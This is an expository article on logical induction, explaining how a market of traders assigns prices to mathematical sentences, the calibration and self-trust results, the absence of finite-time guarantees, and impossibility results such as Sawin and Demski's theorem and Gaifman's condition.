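This doesn't contradict the halting theorem, because the prices may be wrong for any finite number of programs, and the guarantee covers only sequences of programs that all behave alike.

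When traders can find no usable pattern in which statements are true, prices approach the frequency of true statements. For example, the nth statement could be that a certain digit of π is 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that no trader can calculate the digit in time. If the traders also have no other way to predict these digits, the nth statement's price on day n tends to 10 cents as n grows. Each statement's price later moves to $0 or $1 as its digit becomes known.

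Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. Consider the sentences in a sequence that the axioms can prove or disprove, and whose price is about 80 cents on their own day. If there are infinitely many and the share of true ones converges, it converges to about 80%. But the share may never converge. Suppose the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit determines whether all the sentences in a group are true or all are false. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence, yet at the end of every group the share of true sentences so far is at least 90% or at most 10%.

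### Sentences about future prices

Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n will be below 50 cents". Under the reflection principle, a similar sentence, H, had a probability exactly equal to its threshold, and the market price of χₙ likewise ends up close to 50 cents. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above, no price would be stable. But traders' strategies must be continuous in the price, so a trader that goes from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither.

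As n grows, the price of χₙ on day n tends to 50 cents. If it were below 49 cents infinitely often, χₙ would be true on those days and a trader could buy at a sure profit. If it were above 51 cents infinitely often, χₙ would be false on those days and a trader could profit by selling. The exact price makes χₙ either true or false, and anyone can work out which afterwards, but the price comes so close to 50 cents that no trader can profit from the difference. If the threshold in χₙ is 80 cents instead, the price tends to 80 cents, and if the share of true sentences converges, calibration implies that it converges to 80%.

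Ideally, a reasoner would also trust its future opinions, since it will have had more time to think. Conditional on later giving a sentence a probability above 95%, it should give the sentence at least about 95% now. An exact version of this requirement is unreasonable. Let φ be "my probability for this sentence on a certain later day will be below 50%". Conditional on the later probability being 50% or more, φ is false, so its probability now should be near 0, but the exact version requires at least 50%.

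Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version in which the condition is blurred. Choose a threshold p and a small width δ. Instead of asking whether the later price is above p, give each possible later price a weight that is 0 up to p, rises in a straight line to 1 at p + δ, and stays at 1 from there on. Let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Then, with an error that tends to zero over time,

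expected value of (1(φ) × weight) ≥ p × expected value of the weight.

Suppose p = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 for the self-referential φ. The later price will be much closer to 0.5 than to 0.51, so the weight will be almost 0. Both sides of the inequality are then almost 0, and it holds. If p = 0.48 instead, a later price near 0.5 gets the full weight of 1, and the inequality requires the present probability of φ to be at least about 0.48. It holds again, because that probability is about 0.5. Blurring therefore preserves trust in ordinary cases without forcing the reasoner to trust a future price that makes the sentence false.

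### No deadline for good prices

All these guarantees describe what happens as the number of days grows. A logical inductor would still meet the criterion if every price on its first trillion days were changed to zero. Meeting the criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day.

The prices are also incoherent at every finite stage. A program computes each day's prices, so by Mercier and colleagues' theorem they can't be coherent if every axiom has a price of $1. The incoherence is easy to see in Garrabrant and colleagues' construction, where all but finitely many sentences have a price of $0 on any given day. For almost every sentence, the prices of the sentence and its negation therefore add up to $0 instead of $1.

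Early prices can be very inconsistent, even for sentences that the algorithm has considered. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine that on day 17 the price of "A and B" is 12 cents while the price of B is 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second gives a probability of 1,200% for A given B. They cap such values at 100% and prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with B added as an axiom, but this result, like the others, does not constrain the prices on day 17.

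No program can calculate, for every sentence and every ε > 0, a day after which the sentence's price stays above 1 − ε if the sentence is a theorem. If one could, it would be possible to determine whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once. One search would look for a proof, and the other for some ε and some day, after the one calculated for that ε, on which the price is 1 − ε or lower. If the sentence is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search must succeed. One of the searches would therefore always end and give the right answer, but no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic.

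The algorithm is also extremely slow, because it simulates a growing number of traders and finds each day's prices by trying possible lists one after another. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account of reasoning "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Mercier and colleagues object to any probabilities that one can compute only in the limit. A reasoner doesn't know at any finite stage how close the current estimate is, or whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks. The objection is sound for a logical inductor's limiting probabilities. The results about its prices on day n are more informative because they compare those prices with proofs that may arrive much later, but they also don't establish when the prices become good.

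Later work has reduced the running time for a related task. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) studies a reasoner that makes a series of decisions, with hypotheses bidding to make each one. If every hypothesis runs within a certain time, the whole procedure needs at most that time multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes logical induction and the first paper's criterion for rationality as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis in economics, roughly the idea that nobody can reliably beat the market.

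Other researchers have used the criterion without the algorithm. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses bettors of limited ability to train language models, whereas Andrews and Sarkar used Dutch books only to measure the models' incoherence. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using logical induction in programs that decide whether to cooperate by looking for proofs about one another. A search with a fixed budget either finds a proof or does not, but a market price can reflect growing confidence while the search continues.

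### Requirements that still conflict

Logical inductors do not always approach certainty about a true sentence of the form "every whole number has property P", where a program can check P for each number. It seems reasonable that a reasoner should approach certainty as it checks more and more cases. "Peano arithmetic is consistent" has this form, since it means that no proof, however long, ends in a contradiction. For any fixed computable function f, the price on day n of "no proof of up to f(n) characters ends in a contradiction" tends to $1. But the price of the general sentence stays below $1 even in the limit, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

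Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that meeting this requirement has a serious drawback. According to the summary of their theorem in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a computable process that becomes certain of every true sentence of this kind and satisfies some plausible coherence conditions must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true sentences of the next level of complexity. Those sentences have the form "for every number x there is a number y such that R(x, y)", where R is a relation that a program can check. An example is "this program halts on every input", where x is the input and y is the number of steps.

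If a sentence at this next level is false, then for some particular x, the claim that x has no suitable y is a true sentence of the simpler kind. The probability of that claim tends to 1, so the probability of the false sentence tends to 0. If every true sentence at this level also had a limiting probability of at least 0.01, a program could answer "true" whenever the current probability was above 0.005 and "false" otherwise, and its answer for each sentence would eventually settle on the correct one. But no program can do this for every question about whether a program halts on all inputs, even if it may change its answer any finite number of times. Some true sentences at this level must therefore have a limiting probability below 0.01, and the same argument works for any positive number in place of 0.01.

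Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable process can be fully coherent in the limit and also become certain of every true general sentence. They gave up that certainty and kept the rule that no sentence gets a limiting price of 0 or 1 unless the axioms prove or disprove it.

Gaifman's condition, an exact form of the requirement, has even stronger consequences. It requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Mercier and colleagues prove that any coherent distribution that satisfies this condition and gives the axioms probability 1 also gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. Tarski's theorem implies that no formula of arithmetic can define such a distribution, so no program can approximate it even in the limit.

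It is also hard to decide how bets on such sentences should pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers sentences of the form "there is an x such that every y stands in a certain relation to it", which no finite number of checks can settle. Checking only the numbers up to t on day t can give the wrong answer every day. For example, "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it passes each day's check because t is at least as large as every number up to t.
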